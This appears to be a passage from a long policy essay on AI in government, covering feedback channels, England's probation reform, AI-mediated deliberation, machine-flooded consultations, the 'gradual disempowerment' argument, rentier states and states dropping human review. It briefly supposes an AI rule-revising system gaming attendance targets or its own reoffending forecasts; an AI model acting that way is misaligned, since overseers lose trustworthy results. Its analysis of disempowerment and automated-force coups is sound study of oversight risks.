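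That might well be true of grants for loft insulation, but it is unlikely if families need the money to avoid eviction, since they could lose their homes during a few months' delay. The probability of losing the tool is also a guess, but the dispute over Claude shows that this can happen within days and for reasons unrelated to how well the tool works. A manager should make such an estimate before she leaves the posts empty, because the decision will be much harder to reverse afterwards.

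The reasons for using good tools are strong, but they aren't enough to justify letting a department's staff fall to 12. The manager could use the tool for all 2,000 cases and still keep 20 analysts, who would do enough cases by hand to stay in practice. Keeping 20 analysts instead of 12 would cost another $800,000 a year. If she lost the tool, they could handle 1,000 cases a week instead of 480.

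## Feedback loops in government and how AI changes them

An analyst who still assesses some grants by hand may notice that an AI tool has started refusing families it used to accept. Noticing the change is only the first part of a feedback loop. Someone also has to compare the refusals with the purpose of the grants, and someone needs the power to overrule or change the tool. The correction also has to come quickly, because a family facing eviction can't wait two years for it.

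Governments get some implicit feedback because they need people's work, taxes and obedience, but they also have explicit channels for correction.

| Channel | What people observe | What they compare it with | Power to correct | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | How life has gone under the government | Their own aims and values | Voters can remove the government | Up to four or five years |
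| Courts | Harm to the person who sues | The law | Judges can cancel a decision | Months or years |
| Audits | Spending and performance records | The government's stated aims | Auditors can only recommend | Often years |
| Free press | Whatever reporters can find out | What readers expect of officials | None, apart from publicity | Hours to years |
| Public consultation | Problems that respondents foresee or already have | The aims of the proposal | None, though some agencies must answer comments | Weeks or months |

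Only voters and judges can force a government to change course. Auditors, reporters and people who respond to consultations have to persuade someone else to act, but they often know far more than voters or judges about what went wrong. A voter has one vote on everything a government did over several years, so an election can remove the government without revealing which policy turned voters against it.

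### Popper's test

In *The open society and its enemies revisited* (1988), the philosopher Karl Popper asked how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers "without bloodshed, without violence". He argued that this question should replace the question of who should rule, which Plato had answered with the best people and Marx with the workers. Modern democracies allow such a removal because a majority can vote the government out. In an article for Der Spiegel (1987), Popper divided all states into those that allow it and those that don't, whatever they call themselves. He put Britain, Denmark and Norway in the first group, although they are monarchies, and the German Democratic Republic in the second.

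The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces Popper's defence of democracy largely to his view of science, in which researchers make progress by looking for errors in their theories. On this view, a government should expect some of its policies to be wrong and make it easy for people to find and replace them. Popper did not claim that majorities are usually right, and he doubted that any constitution could prevent mistakes.

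Correcting mistakes can matter more than getting decisions right the first time. Suppose a brilliant ruler whom nobody can remove or overrule makes 100 decisions and gets 10 wrong. Each mistake costs $1 million a year and lasts for the 20 years she is in power, so the total is $200 million. An ordinary council gets 30 of the same decisions wrong but corrects each mistake after four years, so its total is only $120 million.

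The ruler would do better than the council if the council took more than about six years and eight months to correct each mistake. Correction also helps much less when a mistake is permanent, as when a city demolishes a neighbourhood for a reservoir it turns out not to need.

Popper thought voters could judge a government only if they knew who was responsible. He opposed proportional representation because it tends to produce coalitions, whose members can blame one another. He probably overstated this, since Denmark and Norway, which he considered good democracies, elect their parliaments proportionally. But a minister who blames her AI system creates the same problem for voters as one who blames her coalition partners.

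He also thought voters were qualified to judge because they had lived with the results. This argument works reasonably well for water prices, which everyone pays, but badly for a service that most voters never see.

### England's probation reform

Probation staff supervise offenders in the community, including people who have just left prison. The £3.7 billion reform that Gilbert criticises split the service in England and Wales. Twenty-one mostly private companies supervised low- and medium-risk offenders from 2015, and part of the companies' pay depended on how many of those offenders committed new crimes, and how often.

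The scheme was designed as a feedback loop that tied the companies' pay to reoffending. *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019), a report by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, describes how the loop failed. The Ministry of Justice could observe only crimes that led to a conviction, and the data took two years to arrive. The ministry could not tell how much of any change was due to the companies, because housing, jobs and drug treatment also affect reoffending, and it had cut short or abandoned the pilots that might have given it a comparison. The contracts also left so much to the companies' discretion that the ministry had few ways to intervene when services got worse.

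The first annual results came out in January 2018, nearly three years and two British general elections after the companies took over. Based on these results, the companies owed £9.3 million in penalties, but the ministry changed the baseline for judging them and paid them £4.9 million instead.

Gilbert's main complaint, that there was "no early signal" that would have let someone intervene, is only partly right, because the ministry had plenty of warnings. Between December 2016 and March 2018, inspectors gave nine of 13 companies negative ratings for their work on protecting the public and reducing reoffending. The chief inspector concluded that scrapping the companies' help for people leaving prison would have a "negligible" effect. But the ministry had signed contracts that made these warnings hard to act on, and faster data alone would not have changed that. This is a reason for caution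 about AI tools that mainly improve observation.

Gilbert also cites a 22% rise in new offences per reoffender, which she says outweighed a small fall in the share of offenders who reoffended. But these figures compare 2011 with early 2017, and they include people who were never on probation. In the National Audit Office's quarterly data, the share was about 28% both when the companies started and two years later, so nearly all of the fall came before they started. Offences per reoffender had also risen from 3.3 to 3.7 before the companies started, and then reached 4.0. Nobody knows how much of the later rise the companies caused, which supports Gilbert's point that their results were impossible to trace.

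In July 2018 the ministry announced that it would end the contracts 14 months early, for financial reasons. The companies had expected to make £269 million but were heading for losses of £294 million, and the ministry feared that several would go bankrupt. Propping up the contracts and then ending them cost at least £467 million. The audit appeared in March 2019, and within three days an opposition politician was quoting it in the House of Commons, according to Hansard's *Privatised Probation System* (2019). He criticised the minister responsible for the reform, who was by then running the transport department.

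Probation returned to full public ownership in 2021. *Final proven reoffending statistics for Community Rehabilitation Companies* (Ministry of Justice, 2022) gave the results for the last group of offenders in January 2022, after the companies' contracts had ended. Ending the contracts did not fix the service either. Its performance fell by 24 percentage points between 2021–22 and 2024–25, according to *NAO flags concerns over Probation Service reform programme* (Dunton, 2025).

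### Weekly rules and two-year results

An AI system could easily draft new probation rules every week. If officials adopted each version, they would revise the rules 104 times before they had two-year results for the first version, which they would have replaced long ago. Someone on probation for a year would live under about 52 versions, so if he stayed out of trouble, it would be very hard to tell which one had helped.

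Weekly revisions would also leave too few people under each version of the probation rules to detect a small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reoffending from 28% to 27%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 31,000 people in each group they compare. If 2,000 people start probation each week, officials would have to keep one version for about 16 weeks to reach that number, however quickly the results came back. Weekly revisions would also be hard on staff, who would have new rules to learn each time. The National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient probation service* (2025) already counts two major reorganisations in 11 years.

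AI could shorten part of the delay by matching police and court records faster. But much of the two years is spent waiting to see whether people reoffend and whether courts convict them, and software can't speed that up.

Officials could instead respond to early signs of trouble, such as missed appointments or lost housing. These signs are useful, but the figures are easy to improve without reducing crime. The chief inspector found that the probation companies had concentrated on their contractual targets rather than on what people leaving prison needed. An AI system that revised the rules weekly to improve attendance might find such shortcuts faster, such as scheduling fewer appointments. Using the system's own forecasts of reoffending would be riskier still, because it would be revising the rules to lower its own forecasts, and officials would wait two years to find out whether those were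 right.

Weekly revision makes sense where results arrive within days, as with traffic signals or the wording of a form. For probation, officials would learn more by testing three versions at once on randomly chosen groups. At 2,000 new people a week, they would have enough participants in under a year and could properly compare the versions two years later. The Emirati plan to have AI monitor laws and suggest amendments would face the same limit with any law whose effects take years to appear.

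### Helping more people take part

AI may do more good by helping governments hear from people before they decide. Public deliberation can be slow. In the United States, patients, doctors and other experts helped write a new formula for allocating donated kidneys, and many of them praised the result, but the process took 20 years. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for faster methods.

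Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a method called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The program uses these predictions to run a simulated election and shows the group the top statements. Participants rank those and criticise the winner, then the machine revises it.

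Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). In a comparison with human mediators, 439 people in 75 groups saw one statement from the AI and one from a human, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time. Groups that used the AI were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people exchanged views without a mediator. After the AI revised its statement in response to participants' criticism, they preferred the new version to the first about two-thirds of the time.

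The result against human mediators is promising but modest. The mediators were randomly chosen participants who had some training and could earn a bonus, but had no chance to revise their statements. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

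Someone also has to decide what makes one statement better than another. Say five residents score two statements about water prices out of 10. The first gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and the second gets 6 from everyone. The first has the higher total, 37 against 30, but one resident strongly rejects it. According to Tessler and colleagues, an earlier system could maximise either the total, which would favour the first statement, or the score of the least satisfied person, which would favour the second. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, and four of the five residents would rank the first statement higher.

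*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection from Volpe, who argues that deliberation should not be organised around consensus at all. A council may find a statement that everyone accepts less useful than a clear account of the remaining disagreements, because it has to settle those.

Governments have mostly used other tools. On Polis, people write short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups those who vote alike and shows where the groups agree. Taiwan's vTaiwan project has used Polis to inform government policy. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes two American examples. The state programme Engaged California began by asking people how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a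 disputed land-use issue. Stanford researchers have tested another platform with the government of Washington, D.C., but according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, the project's coordinator called it "very much in the building stage".

These projects show that governments can take in far more opinions than before, but there is much less evidence that those opinions changed what governments did. Weinberg notes a common complaint that people deliberate and make recommendations but then can't trace any effect. AI could help by matching each recommendation to later decisions and publishing those that officials rejected. People could then see when officials had ignored their recommendations, though they wouldn't gain any power to object.

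Some people may also avoid consultations that use AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If a government used AI to consult the public about its own use of AI, it could therefore miss many of the people most opposed.

Even willing participants have limited time to read and reply. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but a council would then see predictions of what residents think. If a representative got a resident's view of the tariff wrong, the resident and the council might not find out.

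### Flooded consultations

Language models can also produce thousands of objections in minutes. Stokel-Walker reports that a British tool already uses AI to write objections to planning applications, and warns that foreign states could flood consultations with plausible submissions. If 2,000 residents respond to a proposed tariff and 30% oppose it, a company that secretly adds 8,000 machine-written objections raises apparent opposition to 86%.

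Officials can partly protect themselves by weighing arguments instead of counting them. Mass campaigns are not new, and organised ones supplied nearly all the responses to the British water review. Staff can easily group identical letters, but a language model can word each objection differently and invent a household to go with it. An AI tool that sorts responses could then report that 8,000 people share the same concern.

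Letters to a council used to show how strongly people felt, partly because they took effort to write. Someone who spent an evening on one probably cared about the issue. If AI can write a letter in ten seconds, the council learns much less from the number it receives. But the effort also kept some people out, and they may have been among those with the most to lose. A tenant who uses a chatbot to write a clear objection in her second language is taking part in the consultation, and the council should want to hear from her.

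Chris Schmitz, a researcher Stokel-Walker interviewed, suggests letting each citizen say one thing. This would stop a company from posing as 8,000 residents if the council checked identities. But those checks might discourage a tenant who is afraid of her landlord, and they wouldn't show whether people had read what they sent.

### Fewer failures or fewer complaints

AI can also resolve complaints without anyone learning from them. Suppose a billing error overcharges 1,000 households and 50 of them complain. A chatbot refunds all 50 the same day, but the council never sees the complaints, so the other 950 households keep overpaying.

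In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) looked for signs of something similar in ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. Political scientists distinguish "fire-alarm" oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, from "police-patrol" oversight, in which officials look for problems themselves. Niu suspected that digital government was weakening fire-alarm oversight. The study measured public failures with the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on press reports and other public sources, and each state's digital capacity with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which scores online public services from 0 to 1.

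Niu compared each country with itself over time. When a country's index was 0.1 higher, the database was about 10 percentage points less likely to record any AI incident there the following year.

This is weak evidence. It comes from only 80 yearly observations across ten countries, and the main estimate misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A second method meets that threshold but uses only six countries, because the other four had incidents either every year or never. The database also includes failures by private companies, and it isn't obvious why a better government website would reduce news reports of those.

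Niu found no clear link between the index and the number of incidents per person, and interprets this as a sign that failures became less visible rather than less common. Niu says this test covers only years with at least one incident, but reports the same 80 observations as in the main test, some of which had no incidents. This makes the result hard to interpret.

Even a much larger study of this kind couldn't show whether failures had become less common or were more often hidden, because the number recorded depends on both how many happen and what share become public. If a country has 200 failures and 10% become public, the database records 20. If it later records 10, failures may have halved to 100, or there may still be 200 with only 5% becoming public. Niu accepts that the public record can't distinguish between these explanations.

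Niu argues that silence can be dangerous, citing Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In both cases, harm built up for years in a country with highly rated digital services. The cases show that a capable state can hide serious failures, even from itself, but they can't show how often this happens because Niu chose them after they had become scandals.

To find out whether a drop in public incidents means that automated systems have improved, a government could have independent auditors check a random sample of the systems' decisions every year, whether or not anyone has complained. If the error rate has also fallen, there is good reason to think the systems have improved. If it has stayed the same, the failures have probably just become harder to see.

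## Whether people keep power when the state needs them less

Auditing automated decisions costs money and often produces bad news, so a government needs a reason to do it. One reason is that voters may remove it if it treats them badly. Another is implicit feedback, the pressure people can exert by striking, avoiding taxes or refusing to carry out orders. A government that relies on these people can't ignore that pressure for long.

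Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken this pressure. Gradual disempowerment is the claim that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to the economy and culture as well, and expect losses in one area to speed up losses in the others. For the state, the argument runs as follows:

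1. States serve people partly because they need people's taxes, labour and obedience.
2. AI will reduce that need.
3. Voting and other formal channels will then lose much of their force.
4. So states will drift away from what people want.

Few people would deny the first premise as it stands. But *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, goes further and claims that states and economies serve people mostly because people are useful to them. The argument depends on something close to this, because if states served people mainly because of elections and courts, a state that no longer needed its people would still have to listen to them.

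### What a state needs people for

The first thing a state needs from its people is money. In a typical rich democracy, income tax and social security contributions make up about half of all tax revenue, and taxes on purchases make up nearly another third. Suppose a government raises $60 billion a year from wages, $25 billion from sales and $15 billion from company profits. If half its workers walked out, it would lose wage taxes at a rate of $30 billion a year, and many companies would stop making profits. Now suppose AI does most of the work, so that wages bring in $10 billion and profits $65 billion. The same walkout would cost the government $5 billion a year in wage taxes, and most companies would carry on as before.

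Many economists doubt that wages will shrink this much, because there is always more useful work to do and people could do some of it even if machines were better at everything. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, agreed with this in principle in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, but he thinks hiring people could still become more trouble than it is worth, much as firms wouldn't want to employ 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. He may be right eventually, but governments still get most of their money from people who work and shop.

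States also need soldiers and police. Duvenaud points out that the hard part of a coup is convincing commanders and soldiers to accept it. If a few people had administrator access to an army of robots, they would have far fewer people to convince.

Finally, a state needs people to write, interpret and apply its laws. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still formally decide, but who ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the law is. For example, a councillor might dislike the tariff an AI system has proposed and prefer to ban garden watering. If she asks the same system whether the council has the power to do this and the answer is no, she can still vote against the tariff, but she has no way of knowing whether the ban would have been unlawful.

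*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, questions whether this is bad at all. It argues that well-aligned AI systems, meaning ones that reliably pursue the goals people want them to, might govern better than politicians, who are often selfish and incompetent. In the discussion below the post, Kulveit asks whom the systems would be aligned to. If they served the American government as an institution, the people in it could end up rubber-stamping whatever suited the institution. If they served the president personally, the republic would have become a dictatorship. He expects that both the state and its citizens would resist the dictatorship, but they would have less power to do so if the president no longer needed them.

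### Soldiers who hesitated in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could end martial law by majority vote. A colonel in the Capital Defence Command delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because he didn't know their purpose. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, and that he had not passed the order on. Yoon disputed this account. Another officer testified that he had told reinforcements to stop before they crossed a bridge leading to the Assembly.

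Meanwhile, citizens crowded around the building and some Assembly members climbed over the fence to get in. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to the citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who were slow to carry out their orders. The Assembly had the legal right to vote, but it could do so only because the soldiers had not cleared the chamber.

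Officials who refuse or delay orders are a check that automation could remove. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through six officers, each with a 20% chance of refusing or stalling. The chance that it gets through is 0.8^6, or about 26%. If obedient software replaces four of the officers, the chance rises to 64%. Real officers watch each other, so one refusal can encourage others, but fear can spread too. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. Other commanders obeyed, the army killed at least hundreds of people, and Xu went to prison.

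Refusal by officials isn't always good: in the American South, officials defied court orders to desegregate schools. Developers could also build software that refuses unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened soldier. But whoever controls the software could remove that safeguard from every machine at once, whereas Yoon could not change all his soldiers' minds overnight.

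### States that live from oil

If states listen to people because they depend on them, a state that doesn't need its people's taxes should listen less. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described such "rentier states" in 1970, using Iran as his main example. A government that sells oil can keep taxes low, hand out jobs and subsidies, and pay for a large police force. Its citizens then have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money, and less power to insist on one.

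*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, predicts the same of governments that get most of their revenue from taxing AI. It recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose their reason to look after citizens. But the tax would itself give governments an income that doesn't depend on most people's work, so it would help only if citizens had a secure claim to the money. Duvenaud considers Saudi Arabia the closest comparison today. He describes a privileged class there with make-work jobs and very little political freedom. People in a rentier state may therefore live well, at least while the ruler chooses to be generous.

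The evidence that oil weakens democracy is mixed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. But some of these countries may have been autocracies for reasons unrelated to oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, in some cases as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic.

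Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries and kept much more of the money. This fits the theory, which is about income the government controls rather than oil in the ground. Their dating also leaves only a few decades of evidence, mostly from countries that were not democracies when the money arrived.

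Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969. It puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and aims to spend only the fund's expected real return, currently estimated at 3% a year. Norwegian voters still regularly replace their governments. This is good evidence that oil wealth doesn't have to destroy a democracy with strong institutions. But Norway still pays for most of its public spending with other revenue and needs its people as nurses, teachers and soldiers, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state can do without them.

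Alaska may be a closer test of the revenue argument. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and pays each resident a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half. He abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner had promised to restore full payments. So voters who paid no state income tax could still punish a governor, although federal law also protected their right to vote.

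A state can also need people and still treat them badly. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, but its people still have no elected national parliament. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in several Gulf states and cannot vote. A worker whom the state can deport for striking has little bargaining power, however useful her work is. The Khmer Rouge needed Cambodia's farmers and still caused the deaths of around a fifth of the population, which is evidence against Duvenaud's claim that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Being needed gives people power over a state mainly when they can refuse to cooperate as a group and survive the consequences.

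These cases test only part of the argument, because a government can use oil money to pay soldiers and lawyers but not to replace them. If AI replaced taxpayers, soldiers and officials at the same time, its effect could be worse than oil's. AI could also be better than oil in one respect, since it might help citizens understand and challenge what their government is doing.

### Power without work

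People can have power without being useful to the state, as pensioners do. In July 2024 the British government announced that about ten million pensioners would lose a payment that helped with winter heating bills. The cut was so unpopular that in June 2025 the government restored the payment for most of them. Few of these pensioners could have gone on strike, but they and their children could vote.

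In the replies to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's defenders says that old people's influence mostly fades well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with the people who hold power. The heating payments suggest that their votes still carry influence. A better reply is that pensioners live among people whom the state still needs. Many workers have elderly parents, and most expect to retire themselves, so a government that cancelled elections to save money on pensions would face opposition from workers as well as pensioners. The example shows that a large group can keep its power without working, but not that everyone could do so at once.

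Rights can also outlast the conditions that produced them. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age to 18, partly because the government was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Once people have a right, parties compete for their support, courts protect it, and taking it away looks like an attack on everyone. The case shows that a right can survive when one of the main arguments for it disappears, although Kulveit and colleagues could rightly answer that the government still needed these young people's work and taxes.

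People might also keep power through what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work will go to their owners, and that governments could tax any wages the systems did earn at more than 50%. Kulveit replies that both property and taxes depend on the state to enforce them. The critic objects that this is already true today. Another reply in the discussion explains that people with no work to sell would depend much more on the government continuing to respect their rights, because they may have no way to recover if they lose their savings, whereas a worker can earn more.

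*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, responds to the worry that AI will disempower people by arguing that they will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People probably will keep these powers legally, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would still respond when people used them.

### Who would end up with the power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence in this way, but denies that everyone would, because presidents and the heads of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and are few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

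Kulveit doubts that people with formal power would keep real power, citing the British king, who has little say in spending the taxes that officials still collect in his name. Another commenter points out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power knowing what had happened to others. This history makes it less likely that today's leaders would lose their power without noticing.

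For most citizens, though, it matters little whether a state that ignores them is controlled by a few people or by no one. The critic's objection therefore affects predictions about who would benefit from gradual disempowerment much more than predictions about what would happen to voters.

### An AI system for every voter

AI might instead give voters more power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that many of the problems with oversight could be fixed if everyone had an AI system that represented their political interests. A tenant's system could read every council paper, tell her which proposals would raise her rent, and help her find others who object. At present only companies and well-funded campaigns can afford this kind of monitoring. A reader's comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares such a system to prosthetic legs, which let a person walk where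 she likes, rather than a sedan chair, in which others carry her.

Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons it may not be enough. First, people can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate to prevent it, as they have with wars. Second, governments might not allow it. Most people agree that an AI system should refuse to help build a bomb, but a government could also forbid systems from helping to organise an effective protest. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had a restricted version.

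He also expects people without jobs to have more time for politics and more reason to take part, because they would depend on the government for their income. That could make them powerful, but he thinks it would also tempt governments to restrict protest. Today a government that stops people from moving and meeting freely also stops them from getting to work. If it no longer needed their work, such restrictions would harm it much less.

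Whether AI helps voters may therefore depend on timing. If people get good AI representatives while the state still needs its citizens, they can use their votes and strikes to protect their access to those systems, which would be much harder later.

### Time to respond

Some critics think people would notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe, where each loss of influence leads to further losses without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to form movements for and against AI, and expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places. People may even react to what they think AI will do before it happens, much as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money.

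Jedlička is surely right that people will resist. Duvenaud expects this too, and imagines politicians promising that no AI will ever take anyone's job. He doubts they could keep such promises, partly because states compete with each other. Angry people want something to change, but they also need some way to make the government change it.

A slow spread of AI would help people keep power. American factories took about 40 years after the first power stations opened in the 1880s to get most of their power from electric motors. If governments took as long to replace their taxpayers and soldiers, voters would have eight or more elections to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues for waiting because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have stronger AI to help solve it.

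But people can lose the ability to respond during that time. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which governments delegate more to AI because people are slow, people's abilities then waste away, and resistance becomes harder. The housing grants department, which lost 28 of its 40 analysts without dismissing anyone, shows how this could happen. Duvenaud also thinks that a gradual loss of influence would most likely end in a sudden one, such as a coup after a government had automated much of its army. Even a country that had 30 years to adapt to the earlier changes could have only one night to respond to the last one.

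### The premise that carries the most weight

The argument depends most on the claim that elections and courts stop holding a government to account once the state no longer needs its people. If they can still do so, AI could replace most workers and soldiers without taking away anyone's power.

South Korea's case supports the claim that people lose power when the state needs them less, because parliament's vote depended on soldiers hesitating. The cases of Norway, Alaska and Britain's pensioners count against it, but in all three places the government still needed most people of working age. The claim is plausible, especially for armies and police, but no country has yet tested it fully. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* adds that Kulveit and colleagues may have misjudged how well institutions serve people now. If governments already ignore most people whose work they need, no longer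 needing that work would change less than the argument suggests.

Researchers could get better evidence well before any state can do without its people. They could look for places where AI has sharply reduced the share of public revenue that comes from wages, and check whether governments there still change course after losing a vote or a court case. They could also follow groups whose jobs disappear early. It would be evidence against the claim if these groups kept their benefits and still won political fights against people with jobs, as British pensioners did, and evidence for it if their benefits fell year after year even though they voted as often as before.

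Armies and police forces need a separate test, because a government could replace soldiers long before it replaced most taxpayers. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a leader gave an unlawful order to a largely automated force and a court or parliament blocked it. Waiting for a real case would be dangerous, but a government could run exercises in which independent judges send unlawful orders through the system to see whether any person or machine refuses them.

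## Ways to keep institutions under human control

A government spends some money and loses some speed when it tests its forces with unlawful orders and keeps officers who might refuse them. Its rivals may not accept these losses, so states and agencies that leave decisions to people could lose out to those that don't. This is the main reason to doubt that people can keep control of their institutions.

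Governments that hold back from using AI also face risks. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) start from the idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its people and one too weak to govern. AI could push a country out on either side, by giving the state more power to watch and control people, or by making companies and other groups so capable that the state loses its legitimacy. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock warns that bad actors will "run circles around" a government that adopts AI too slowly.

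Many governments seem to worry about falling behind in AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes governments loosening AI rules in the name of innovation and competitiveness. Those rules mostly bind companies, but officials could use the same argument against limits on their own use of AI.

Agencies can also come under pressure at home, as AI makes it easier for people to file requests. The host of ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State* says he filed one freedom-of-information request in seven years and then five in two weeks. If AI helps everyone file ten times as many, an office that used to spend 30 minutes on each request will have only three minutes. Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former chief information officer, tells him that governments should redesign their services around AI agents rather than add red tape to keep requests down.

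Some rulers want fewer people who can obstruct them. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* explains that autocrats have usually had to choose between capable subordinates, who might overthrow them, and loyal ones, who govern badly. AI could let autocrats watch their officials more closely or do without them. According to the post, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced this year that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years, which goes well beyond the advisory role he described earlier.

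The post expresses doubt that such projects will succeed, partly because a ruler would still need engineers to build and run the systems. It also describes a Chinese system, Zero Trust, that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, which kept the system from gaining power over those officials but was hardly for the public's benefit.

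### Two states competing for factories

Suppose two neighbouring states compete for chemical plants. In each, an AI system can rule on a company's application in minutes, and the state can either have officials review the rulings or let them stand. Review costs $20 million a year. Without it, the state approves some unsafe plants, which cause an average of $40 million of damage a year. If only one state drops review, it approves plants faster and takes $50 million of business a year from the other.

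| What one state gains or loses in a year | The other state reviews | The other state does not review |
|---|---|---|
| It reviews | −$20 million | −$70 million |
| It does not review | +$10 million | −$40 million |

A state is $30 million better off without review, whatever its neighbour does, so both states drop it and lose $40 million each. If both kept it, they would lose only $20 million each.

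Let C be the cost of review, E the expected damage from errors that review would prevent, and A the business a state can take by being faster. A state drops review when

E < A + C

If E is also greater than C, both states end up worse off for dropping review. If E is smaller than C, review costs more than the damage it prevents, so on these figures neither state should carry it out.

States will keep review if errors do enough damage. If unsafe plants caused $80 million of damage, a state that dropped review would lose more than it gained, even if its neighbour had already dropped it. But a government may count only the harm to its own people. If the wind carried half the pollution across the border, each government would count only $40 million of the damage, and both states would drop review again.

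Faster, cheaper review reduces both the money a state saves by skipping review and the business it wins by doing so. Suppose officials use AI tools to find the doubtful applications and check those within a day. Review might then cost $5 million, and skipping it might win only $10 million of business, because the reviewing state is now nearly as fast. A state would gain $15 million by skipping review, well below the $40 million of damage, so each state would keep review without any agreement. This works only if the quicker review still catches the errors.

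The states could also share a rule. A national government could require review and fine any state that dropped it. If inspectors caught half of the violations, the fine would have to exceed $60 million to cancel the $30 million gain. If they caught one in ten, it would have to exceed $300 million. Two independent countries have no such government above them, but each could keep review for as long as the other did. A country that dropped review would gain $30 million in the first year, but once its rival dropped it too, it would lose $20 million a year compared with both keeping it. This would deter a country only if its rival would notice, and a country could hide that it had dropped review by paying people to approve everything.

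In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Restraint should be easier here than almost anywhere else, because a mistake could destroy both countries and keeping a few people in the decision has little downside. Even so, neither country can inspect the other's systems to confirm that people remain in control.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* acknowledges that some of its safeguards could slow adoption. It prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly, because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. The example supports this preference, but it leaves out legitimacy and other unpriced reasons for keeping decisions with humans. A government that relies on those reasons should expect to give something up for them.

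### Decisions reserved to people

A legislature can list decisions that only a person may make, so that officials do not come to delegate them to a tool out of habit. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sorts government systems into four levels by their likely impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two. However, departments assess their own systems, so one that wanted to avoid this requirement would have a reason to rate the impact lower.

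For the use of force, Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise an action, restricting where autonomous weapons can operate, and limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. It notes that a Pentagon directive currently governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the government could rescind it at any time. An agency shouldn't be able to repeal, by itself, a rule that binds it.

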